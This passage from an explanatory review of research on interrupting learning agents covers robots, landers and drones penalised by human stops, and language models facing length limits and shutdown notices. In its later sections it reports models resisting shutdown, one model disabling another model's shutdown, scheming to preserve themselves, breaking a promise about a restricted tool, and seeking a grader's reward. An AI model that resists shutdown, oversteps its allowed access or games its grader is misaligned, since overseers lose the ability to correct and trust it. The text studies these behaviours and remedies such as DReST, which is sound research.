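Continued learning was evidently the main cause. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so updates from ordinary play also change what it has learned about the forbidden zone. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting. Long after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent.

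The dogs in the shuttle box kept jumping because they never found out that the shocks had stopped. The Pong agent also learned to avoid the punished act, but its avoidance faded while the penalty was still in force, and it needed an occasional penalty to restore it. An agent that stores its values in a table would not forget like this, because an entry changes only when the agent visits that state. Since the Pong agent did forget, designers can't assume that a robot will avoid the corridor for as long as the dogs kept jumping, especially if it goes on learning from other jobs.

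Supervision also took little human time only because the new agent caused catastrophes so often. The Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes in Pong. One came up every 166 frames, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, so collecting the examples took about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned caution, catastrophes came up about once in 100,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

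### A penalty and nothing else

The Atari agents also earned points for playing well. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) also kept a task reward, and showed that emergency stops could greatly reduce the experience an agent needs, with a small drop in final performance. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removed the task reward. Its robot gets −1 for the step just before an expert intervenes and 0 for every other step, and learns to maximize the total.

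Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, while one that learned to avoid the intervention should stay out of situations that require it and may drive better than the safety driver.

For this to work, the expert has to intervene mostly when the robot is doing badly. In simulations, Luo and colleagues compared an expert like this with one that intervened at random. The better-timed expert almost always stepped in if the robot's action was clearly worse than its own, and seldom did otherwise. They also tested a standard method in which the robot imitates the expert's corrections. These are the scores with the least skilled expert for each task, on a scale where 100 is the score of a strong reference policy:

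| Task | Expert's own score | Penalty, well-timed interventions | Penalty, random interventions | Imitating the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Random interventions resemble the control condition of a punishment experiment, because their timing is unrelated to what the learner does. The robots did much better when the penalty depended on their actions than when interventions were random, so they had learned more than a general reaction to interventions. They also did far better than the experts supervising them, because noticing bad walking takes less skill than walking does.

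The timing of interventions mattered less when the expert was good. With the best expert, the walking robot scored 109 when interventions were well timed and 107 when they were random. The robot may have learned from the expert's steering, because the expert could take over for a few steps after intervening and those steps carried no penalty. The robot also started with a small set of examples.

The method worked on a real robot arm with a human supervisor. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of attempts.

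### Many ways to be left alone

If a person steps in whenever a robot's peg drifts off course, the robot can avoid interventions only by inserting the peg. Most supervisors are less demanding, and in 2026 the developers of Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT) worked out what happens when supervisors object to some mistakes and ignore everything else.

Their argument starts from the number of interventions that a policy can expect:

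expected interventions = sum over all s and a of d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor steps in when the robot takes action a in state s, and d(s, a) is the share of its time that the robot spends taking that action in that state, usually with later time counting for less. Neither factor can be negative, so the lowest possible total is zero, and every policy that spends no time where the supervisor might intervene reaches it. These policies all avoid interventions equally well, however differently they behave.

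Suppose the warehouse supervisor presses the button only when the robot enters the corridor while people are in it. The robot is never stopped if it takes the long way round, stays in the loading bay all day, drives in circles round the shelves, or divides its time among the three. Without a reward for deliveries, these behaviors all score equally, and chance events in training will determine which one the robot learns.

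The range of possible policies shrinks as the interventions reveal more. If the supervisor also presses the button when the robot idles or wastes time, the robot may have to make deliveries to avoid interruption. RIFT's developers prove that if all the remaining policies do almost equally well at the task, it hardly matters which one the robot learns. They also prove that no general rule for choosing among the remaining policies is safe, because whichever policy the rule selects, another would do better at some task.

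### A lander that stays in the air

RIFT's developers demonstrated the problem in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated exercise in which a program fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. They recorded how a skilled program flew, then wrote rules that stopped the craft in situations the skilled program never got into, such as descending too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only from the penalty, as in Luo and colleagues' method, soon avoided nearly all the stops by keeping away from the ground, and it did not land.

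Slow descents were allowed, so the agent could have avoided the stops by landing gently, but staying in the air avoided them just as well. Different training runs also produced quite different flight paths, as one would expect if many policies are equally good under the penalty.

Something similar happened in Half Cheetah, where a simulated animal has to run forward. The agent that learned from the penalty alone bounced up and down and moved forward slowly. An engineer who counted only interventions would have considered both agents successful.

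RIFT also uses a policy that the agent already has, such as one learned by imitating demonstrations. The agent loses a point when the supervisor steps in, and also loses a little whenever its choice of actions departs from that policy's. The weight ω determines how much this second penalty counts. If ω is zero, only the penalty for interventions remains.

The agent with RIFT learned to land under the same stopping rule. When the rule covered only sideways movement, the agent sometimes crashed, because hitting the ground too hard never triggered a stop.

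The RIFT experiments also used a simulated expert that stepped in whenever the agent's action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. The thresholds were 5, 3 and 1 points, in a game where a successful landing scores at least 200. A lower threshold means more interventions and so more information about the task. Adding the earlier policy raised the share of successful landings at every threshold, and helped most when the interventions gave the least information. The best value of ω was also higher when the interventions gave less information, though values within about a factor of ten of it worked nearly as well.

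The earlier policy helps only if it contributes something the interventions don't. Giving RIFT an earlier policy that had learned only from interventions brought no meaningful improvement, even though that policy landed about half the time, as often as one that had helped in another experiment. A randomly initialised policy made the results worse than the penalty alone. With ω set to 100, the agent stayed so close to its earlier behaviour that it didn't improve.

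The earlier policy already partly encodes how to reach the pad, so it gives the lander an alternative to the punished act. The second route to food did the same for the rats in Whiting and Mowrer's experiment.

### The act, the cue or the place?

The lander that stays in the air resembles a rat that has been shocked in the dark half of a box and now stays in the bright half. Both stay out of a place where something unpleasant happened. But the rat prefers the dark, so its staying out shows that the shock outweighs this preference. The lander that learns only from the penalty gets no reward for landing, so its staying in the air is weak evidence that it has learned to avoid the ground itself. It may have learned only to avoid fast descents, and then had no reason to come down slowly.

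One helpful test would be to reward landing once the penalties had ended, and compare how soon the interrupted agent and one with no history of interventions began to land. If the interrupted agent took much longer, it would have learned something about the place. If it soon began to land but kept its speed down, it would have learned about the act. Starting the craft just above the pad in a slow descent would not be enough to tell these apart, because the agent could fly off or hover without having learned that the ground was dangerous.

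The agent with RIFT had a reason to land, so its behaviour is better evidence. In another experiment, the researchers tightened the rule on falling speed until it stopped even the skilled program's descents. The agent then approached the pad more slowly than in the demonstrations or under its earlier policy. If it missed, it sometimes circled round and tried again. It had changed the act that led to stops but still went to the place where they happened. Similarly, the cattle in the paddock kept grazing near a virtual fence and turned back at the tone.

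The lander experiments had no separate warning cue. The craft could use only its own speed and position, which also determined whether the supervisor would step in. An agent with a warning light might learn something different, and these results don't show what it would learn.

### When the stop comes late or by mistake

A human supervisor needs time to react. To simulate this, RIFT's developers delayed each intervention by a number of steps. They also made the supervisor step in when nothing was wrong, or miss some of the occasions when it should have stepped in. They measured the share of successful landings with the supervisor switched off:

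| Supervisor | Penalty alone | Penalty and earlier policy (RIFT) |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| 4 steps late | 46% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| 90% chance of a mistaken stop during a good landing | 67% | 91% |
| 99% chance of a mistaken stop during a good landing | 59% | 61% |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop | 45% | 99% |
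| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

Most of the figures for the penalty alone are uncertain by 15 to 25 percentage points either way, so the differences between the shorter delays may be due to chance, but the collapse at 32 steps is much too large to be. At the simulator's standard 50 steps a second, 32 steps take about two-thirds of a second, a realistic time for a person to notice a problem and press a button.

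Delay also weakened punishment for the rats in Solinas and colleagues' experiment, but those rats kept doing what was punished, whereas the lander failed at its task. We can't tell from a low success rate whether the lander was still descending too fast or had become even less likely to descend.

The learning rule suggests that a delayed penalty could do both. The penalty keeps its full size but falls on whatever the craft is doing when it arrives. A pilot program that descended too fast and then braked would get the penalty while braking. Some of the loss would still count against the fast descent, because values pass backwards from later states to earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 point counts as about 0.72 when it comes 32 steps later. But the program could also learn to avoid braking, or anything else it happened to be doing when the penalty arrived. People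 playing the planets game faced a similar problem when the pirate ship appeared after they had clicked on another planet.

One way to deal with this is to penalize several of the steps before a person takes over, as *Res-HIL* (2026) does with a robotic hand. The hand loses the most points for the last step and fewer for each earlier one, since the earlier steps are less likely to have caused the takeover. Only the first few takeovers in an episode count, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for completing the task. A possible drawback is that later takeovers in the episode carry no penalty, so if the hand can keep track of when it has reached the limit, it has less reason to be careful.

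Missed interventions do less harm than mistaken ones in these experiments. If the supervisor misses nine out of ten, the average penalty for an agent's error falls from 1 point to 0.1, but it still discourages the error. A mistaken stop ends the flight, so the agent also loses the experience that would have followed. With a 99 per cent chance of a mistaken stop in each good landing, agents seldom completed a landing, and RIFT lost almost all its advantage.

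The supervisors in these tests were programs that followed clear rules, even when the researchers added noise. *Q-OIL* (2026), which analyses people correcting robot arms, found that their corrections were often far from ideal and could differ from what the robot was learning to do. RIFT's success rates of 99 per cent may therefore be hard to match with human supervisors. *Q-OIL* describes a training method that gives interventions less influence as they become rarer, so the robot relies increasingly on the task reward.

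All these tests also used policies that had finished learning. They show what the agent did with nobody to stop it, but not whether the lesson would have lasted if the agent had kept learning without a supervisor. The Pong agents are a reason to doubt that it would have.

### A stop that punishes without a penalty

RIFT also reports that an emergency stop can act as a punishment even when it carries no penalty. In this test, interventions still ended the flight but the penalty was set to zero, so the agent should have kept flying like its earlier policy. But when each stop was recorded as a true ending, the agent increasingly avoided interventions and its success rate collapsed.

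The reason is the one that Pardo and colleagues identified for time limits. Suppose the agent would expect to earn 10 more points if it were not stopped, so that with a discount factor of 0.9 its last action is worth 9. With a 1-point penalty, that value falls to 8 if the stop is recorded only as a break in the recording, but to −1 if it is recorded as a true ending. A designer who believes each stop subtracts 1 point may therefore be subtracting 10.

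RIFT therefore uses the second kind of record, so that only the penalty determines how strongly an intervention discourages the agent. The stop with no explicit penalty was aversive by the test for punishment, because agents avoided what led to it. Like the pigeons' timeout, it took away future reward.

### A drone that loses its thread

The drone in Conrad and colleagues' simulations flew worse after a supervisor had taken over its steering, but it had not learned to avoid anything. It depended on its running memory because it saw where its destination was for only five of every 45 steps, and its information about other aircraft was often old or missing. A policy without memory reached the destination in about 10 per cent of flights, even with just three other aircraft around.

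To measure the effect of an override, Conrad and colleagues ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. They left out collisions during the override or in the first 15 steps after handback, because the supervisor might have caused them. They then counted the pairs in which only the interrupted drone collided or failed.

The standard policy's memory does not record who was steering. In the three redesigned versions, the policy receives a signal that someone replaced its last action, together with the action it had proposed.

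| Outcome caused by the override | Standard memory | Redesigned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Collision after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
| Mission failure | 23% | 7–14% |
| Mission failure when a person steered | 65% | 21–25% |

The last row is based on 40 flights per design, all with the same human operator, so it is only a rough indication. When nobody interrupted them, the redesigned policies flew about as well as the standard one or better.

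An override also leaves the drone in a different place, which could explain some of the failures. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues took the memory from an interrupted drone at handback and put it into the matching drone that had flown undisturbed. The second drone's position and view stayed the same, but the collision rate rose by 4.6 per cent, so the altered memory was harmful in itself. It changed how the drone steered, and therefore where it went and what it observed, which altered its memory further.

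A single long override caused more missions to fail than several short ones. One 20-step override caused about 48 per cent of missions to fail, compared with about 30 per cent for four five-step overrides. Three ten-step overrides caused about 35 per cent to fail, even though the supervisor steered for longer in total. Flying by itself between overrides probably let the drone realign its memory with its own steering.

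None of this is learned avoidance. The drone's reward contained no penalty for overrides, and Conrad and colleagues left the supervisor's steps out of the policy updates. In the main tests, the overrides came at times fixed in advance, so the drone could not have prevented them by flying differently. The closest parallel in animals is warm-up, the temporary dip in a rat's avoidance after a break, which Myers and colleagues also attribute to interference in their model.

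Someone watching a drone fly badly after every override could still mistake this for resistance and might penalise it, which would not repair its memory. Conrad and colleagues found that clearing the memory at handback led to more collisions, because the drone also lost information it still needed about its destination and the traffic. A simple way to tell disruption from learned avoidance is to start a new flight with a fresh memory and no override. A disrupted drone should fly normally again, while one that had learned to avoid overrides should still avoid the situations that used to trigger them.

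## Language models that are cut off or told to shut down

Engineers and researchers interrupt language models in two settings. During training, a program ends any answer that exceeds a length limit, and training then adjusts the model based on the score of the cut-off answer. In a shutdown test, researchers tell a trained model that it is about to be switched off and record what it does. The test doesn't change the model, so it shows only what earlier training and the current instructions lead the model to do.

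### Answers that run out of room

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When engineers train a model on math problems with reinforcement learning, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. Models trained this way often write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, and some reach the length limit before they answer.

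In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and two universities report what happened when they changed how such answers counted. They started from a common method called GRPO. In their setup, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and the program compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and any other answer about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a sound derivation that reaches the length limit one line before the end is penalized as much as nonsense.

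Pardo and colleagues dealt with time limits by filling in the estimated value of what would have come next. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so the designer has to choose between cruder options:

- Score the unfinished answer as a failure. *DAPO* describes a punitive score as the default.
- Add a graded penalty for length. The ByteDance team set the limit at 20,480 tokens and started the penalty at 16,384. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, loses half a point. One that reaches the limit without an answer loses a whole point on top of the −1 for failing.
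- Leave the unfinished answer out of the update, so that it makes nothing more or less likely.

These options can train a model to behave in opposite ways. Suppose a model can either guess quickly, which is right 30 per cent of the time, or work through a derivation that takes 18,432 tokens. The derivation is always right if the model finishes it, but the model finishes only 20 per cent of the time.

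| How the program treats unfinished answers | Average score of a quick guess | Average score of a long derivation | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | −0.4 | −0.6 | Guessing |
| Graded penalty | −0.4 | −1.5 | Guessing |
| Left out | −0.4 | 1 (finished derivations only) | The long derivation |

The last row shows the bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned about when they discussed deleting interrupted histories. Four out of five derivations fail, but the model learns only from the one that succeeds.

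In the ByteDance team's experiments, leaving out unfinished answers nevertheless raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 30 per cent with plain GRPO to 36 per cent. Another change raised the score to 38 per cent, and adding the graded penalty raised it to 41 per cent. The competition has 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to about two problems and the gain from the graded penalty to about one. The team averaged the scores over 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces random variation in the test results but not between training runs.

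Later results are less favourable. *VL Norm* (2025) tried both remedies on a smaller model that solved number puzzles, and neither improved its performance. Leaving out unfinished answers produced the longest responses, and the graded penalty produced the shortest. According to *VL Norm*, the short responses limited how much the model explored. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) trained models to write code and left out varying proportions of the answers that hit the limit. When more of these answers were left out, response length grew faster and ended up closer to the maximum. The models also reached their first peak in performance sooner, but the peak was lower. Response length grew about as fast with 30 per cent of these answers left out as with all of them left out.

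These comparisons come close to the test for punishment. The models faced the same kind of limit, but they gave shorter answers when hitting it counted against them. The limit therefore punished long answers because of how the program scored them, not because of the interruption itself.

Models can adapt to a length limit quickly. At the start of training in *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of the answers ran over the limit, and fewer did as training went on. *PAEC* used a tight limit, under 8,192 tokens, and acknowledges that a larger one might help models that rely on longer reasoning. Raising the limit after training would help show whether such a model had learned to be brief in general, in which case its answers would stay short, or something more like finishing in time, in which case they would grow.

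### What else a penalty on length can teach

A model can shorten its answers by cutting repetition, but it can also leave out checks, skip steps or guess. All of these reduce the number of unfinished answers, so that number alone doesn't show which the model is doing. The number of times a supervisor presses the robot's button has the same limitation.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty with a narrow target. The developers wanted one version of the model to answer directly, without thinking aloud, so they reduced the reward for correct answers that contained expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me think", with larger reductions for more of them. Near the end of training, the average answer to a mathematics problem contained 7.3 of these expressions without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The rate per thousand characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, so part of the drop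 probably came from shorter answers. Because the penalty applies only to these expressions, a model could in principle go on reconsidering its steps in different words. The developers did not apply the penalty to the version meant to reason at length.

Answers can also get shorter without any penalty, so shrinking answers alone don't show that one was applied. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound. Under plain GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, the answers shrank almost to nothing because the model could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded good reasoning steps, the answers grew until training became unstable, unless a length penalty kept their length stable.

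Treating long answers as failures can work well when the designer wants short answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer within a fixed length and 0 for everything else. It cites earlier evidence that this rule can match the best available trade-offs between accuracy and length, provided the rest of the training method suits it. The rule does harm when the limit is there only to save computing time and the problems need longer answers.

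### Thirteen models and a shutdown notice

The best-known shutdown tests come from Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes their method and results. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through the list, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as having resisted shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

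Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user instructed the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the current task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

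Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence about catastrophic risks, because they come from a single harmless task and the problem was largely with one model. That is fair for the runs with a clear instruction about shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, so a designer could not have relied on any of the three to stop by default.

According to ScienceAlert, Palisade thinks the models were more likely trying to complete their task than to survive, since they had been told to solve problems that a shutdown would have left unsolved. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind put more weight on ambiguity. A model that receives a task and then a conflicting notice has to work out which one the user cares about more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* they changed the instructions to remove this conflict, and the resistance disappeared.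 According to Thorstad, this held for three leading models. It also held when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is hard to explain if the models were trying to preserve themselves.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda think that even with their wording, resistance could return if the test were modified, or show up occasionally in a large enough number of runs.

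The two explanations overlap, since the unfinished task is the only reason the instructions are ambiguous here. Thorstad compares this to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog prefers to eat it if nobody objects, but does what its owner asks. Similarly, GPT-5 almost always carried on with the problems unless it was told to allow a shutdown, and then it never did.

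Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a later Google DeepMind finding that supports the same conclusion. When prompts did not stress the importance of achieving a goal, the risk that models would scheme or sabotage to preserve themselves dropped to almost nothing. The team added that businesses hardly ever stress goals this way in their prompts.

The same article describes experiments from Berkeley and Santa Cruz that tested whether a model would protect a second model from shutdown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash sometimes disabled the shutdown of a model it had previously had good interactions with. Neither unfinished tasks nor emphatic prompts fully explain this. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that their prompts did not emphasise completing the assigned task. Saving another model also doesn't obviously help a model with its own work,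 so the cause may be something the models picked up in training, perhaps from human writing about loyalty.

All these tests used models from 2025 and early 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The effect of wording is more useful because a tester can check it again on any new model.

### Resistance without a history of stops

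Pigeons that peck to postpone a timeout have been through many timeouts, and dogs that jump to avoid a shock have felt it before. The models in Palisade's test had only read a shutdown notice. Their weights did not change during the test, so nothing could carry over from one run to the next, and whatever made o3 resist was already there before the first notice appeared.

Changing a sentence in the instructions immediately changed the models' behaviour. The message in the planets game similarly changed many players' behaviour at once. Avoidance that an animal has learned from experience usually takes many trials to change.

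To show that a model had learned to avoid interruptions, researchers would need to compare it with a second copy that was interrupted just as often in training, but at times unrelated to what it did. The punishment experiments used the same control. Palisade's researchers instead compared thirteen models that differed in many ways, and they did not control how often any of them had been interrupted in training.

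Training could still have contributed more generally. A model rewarded for finishing difficult problems may have learned to persist, and that persistence can look like resistance when the model is told to shut down.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that the reward does not target. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts. The selection part depends on how strongly the trait is associated with success, and the transmission part covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. Suppose the reward does not target persistence, but the model keeps trying after an obstacle in half of its answers, with an average reward of 0.6, and gives up in the other half, with an average reward of 0.4. If answers spread in proportion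 to their reward, the persistent ones will make up 60 per cent of the next round.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics and tracked three patterns of activity inside it. At the start, one pattern was correlated with correct answers, one with wrong answers and one with neither. A pattern's initial correlation with reward predicted whether training would strengthen or weaken it, but not by how much. The patterns had nothing to do with shutdown, so the experiment shows that traits can spread this way, but not that resistance to shutdown did.

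### Pleasing the grader

A model could also learn to seek the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be the program that scores answers in training or a monitor that checks the model later.

A model that does what the grader rewards may only be trying to help its user, who often wants the same thing. To tell these motives apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader preferred one style of writing program loops and the user or developer preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured how often each copy used the first style and subtracted the second copy's share from the first's. If the first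 copy uses it in 80 per cent of programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other pairs, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. As a check, they measured two models that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their scoring. One model's gap rose from 33 to 86 points during this training and the other's rose much less, which matched those researchers' view of how deeply each model had learned to cheat.

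The same dependence appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete the task without it. The documents had described the grader as rewarding either honesty or success, and this strongly affected whether the late version of o3 kept its promise. It affected the early version much less.

This may not happen to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but the o3 result comes from one training run, so it is not yet clear how common the effect is.

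A reward-seeking model has a reason to avoid being stopped if it believes that the grader counts an unfinished task as a failure, even if nobody has ever stopped it before. The same model would stop readily if it believed that the grader rewarded stopping, but perhaps only while it thought somebody was grading. The learners in the absent-supervisor gridworld behaved similarly, although they could see the supervisor and had learned about the penalty through trial and error. Højmark and colleagues did not test shutdown, so these predictions about reward-seeking models are inferred from their results on coding style and honesty.

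Varied training may favour reward-seeking over simpler habits. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough.

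Training on many kinds of task can favour a general strategy of seeking reward over a trick that suits only one kind, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and a strategy's odds rise by 1 per cent in each update where it earns reward. With one kind of task, the odds of the trick and the general strategy both grow about 21,000-fold, so whichever was more common at first stays ahead. With ten equally common kinds, the trick earns reward in only 100 updates and its odds grow 2.7-fold, while the general strategy's odds still grow 21,000-fold. The general strategy would then overtake the trick even if it started a thousand times rarer.

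Avoiding stops could be a general strategy of this kind, because a stop that counts as a failure reduces reward in every task. Varied training would then reinforce it more than a habit that helps in only one task, but only if the model can influence the stops. If it can't, as with a fixed length limit, varied training should reinforce finishing early.

### When the user changes the request

Many interruptions change an agent's task without ending it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied these interruptions in language models that used websites, for instance to shop or to find a route on a map. They split the request for each of 165 tasks into an incomplete or mistaken first message and later messages that added a detail, corrected an error or withdrew a condition. When there was only one interruption, it usually came 60 per cent of the way through the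 agent's original run.

| Model | No update | One update | Two updates | Three updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

Each message gave the agent information it needed to answer correctly, and none stopped the agent or undid its work. The rising percentages show that the agents used at least some of that information, but not that interruptions helped them. Measuring how much the interruption itself hurt performance would require comparing these agents with agents that had the complete request from the start.

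Zou and colleagues report tasks that an agent completed without the update but failed with it. When the update added a detail, each model had one to five such tasks, compared with 27 to 70 that it completed only with the update. They also interpret DeepSeek's decline from 35 tasks to 34 after the third update as a sign that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, but a difference of one task is too small to show this.

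In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user told it to start from a different place, a museum called Randyland. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported the times for the wrong journey. A successful agent corrected the form and recalculated the route.

Like the simulated drone after an override, the agent was working from outdated information. Zou and colleagues summarise work by Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that performance dropped severely when they interrupted models mid-reasoning or changed the problem. Neither result suggests that the models had learned to avoid interruptions.

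### Rewards that take no account of length

If models resist being stopped because longer runs earn more reward, designers could change the reward to remove that advantage. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has developed this idea from a set of theorems about when an agent will interfere with its own shutdown button.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. A second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A third shows that the more an agent cares about later rewards, the more it will give up now to control the button later. A robot with a discount factor of 0.9 would give up 1 point now to prevent a loss of 10 points up to 21 steps away.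 With a discount factor of 0.99, it would do so for a loss up to 229 steps away.

The theorems suggest a possible solution, an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs. Ordinary indifference would be fragile. If a robot were indifferent between a short shift with three deliveries and a long one with five, adding a sixth delivery to the long shift would make the robot prefer it and give the robot a reason to protect it. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, in which the agent has no preference and a small improvement to one option doesn't create one. For example, a person may have no preference between two very different careers, and still have none after one of them offers a slightly higher salary.

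Thornley and colleagues proposed a way to train for this, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through a series of runs and can influence how long each one lasts. Its score for a run depends on the share of the reward available at that length that it collects, and the score shrinks each time it repeats a length it has already chosen. Suppose each repetition multiplies the score by 0.9. An agent that collects all the reward in four long runs scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or 3.44. With two long runs and two short ones, it scores 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9, or 3.8. The agent therefore does best by mixing the lengths and collecting as much reward as it can in every run.

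Under this scheme, the warehouse robot would gain nothing from jamming the button to get a longer shift. If jamming made it miss one of the ten points available in the long shift, it would collect only nine-tenths of them, and its score would fall.

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST on agents in gridworlds, where pressing a button postponed the end of the run. The agents learned to choose short and long runs about equally often and to collect most of the reward available in each. These agents were much simpler than a language model, and the experiments did not show whether a language model trained this way would accept a shutdown notice halfway through a list of problems.

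Thorstad objects that such methods impose a high "safety tax", making the agent less useful. A simple calculation supports this when the agent can choose how long to work. If a long shift allows ten deliveries and a short one four, an agent that picks each half the time averages seven, three fewer than one that always works the long shift. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and a clear instruction was enough to prevent resistance in most of the models that Palisade tested.

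The method is also hard to apply to answers that reach the length limit during training. A designer can measure how well a robot used a short shift by the boxes it delivered, but a mathematical proof that stops halfway has no final answer to check. To score it fairly, the designer would first need a way to judge unfinished reasoning.
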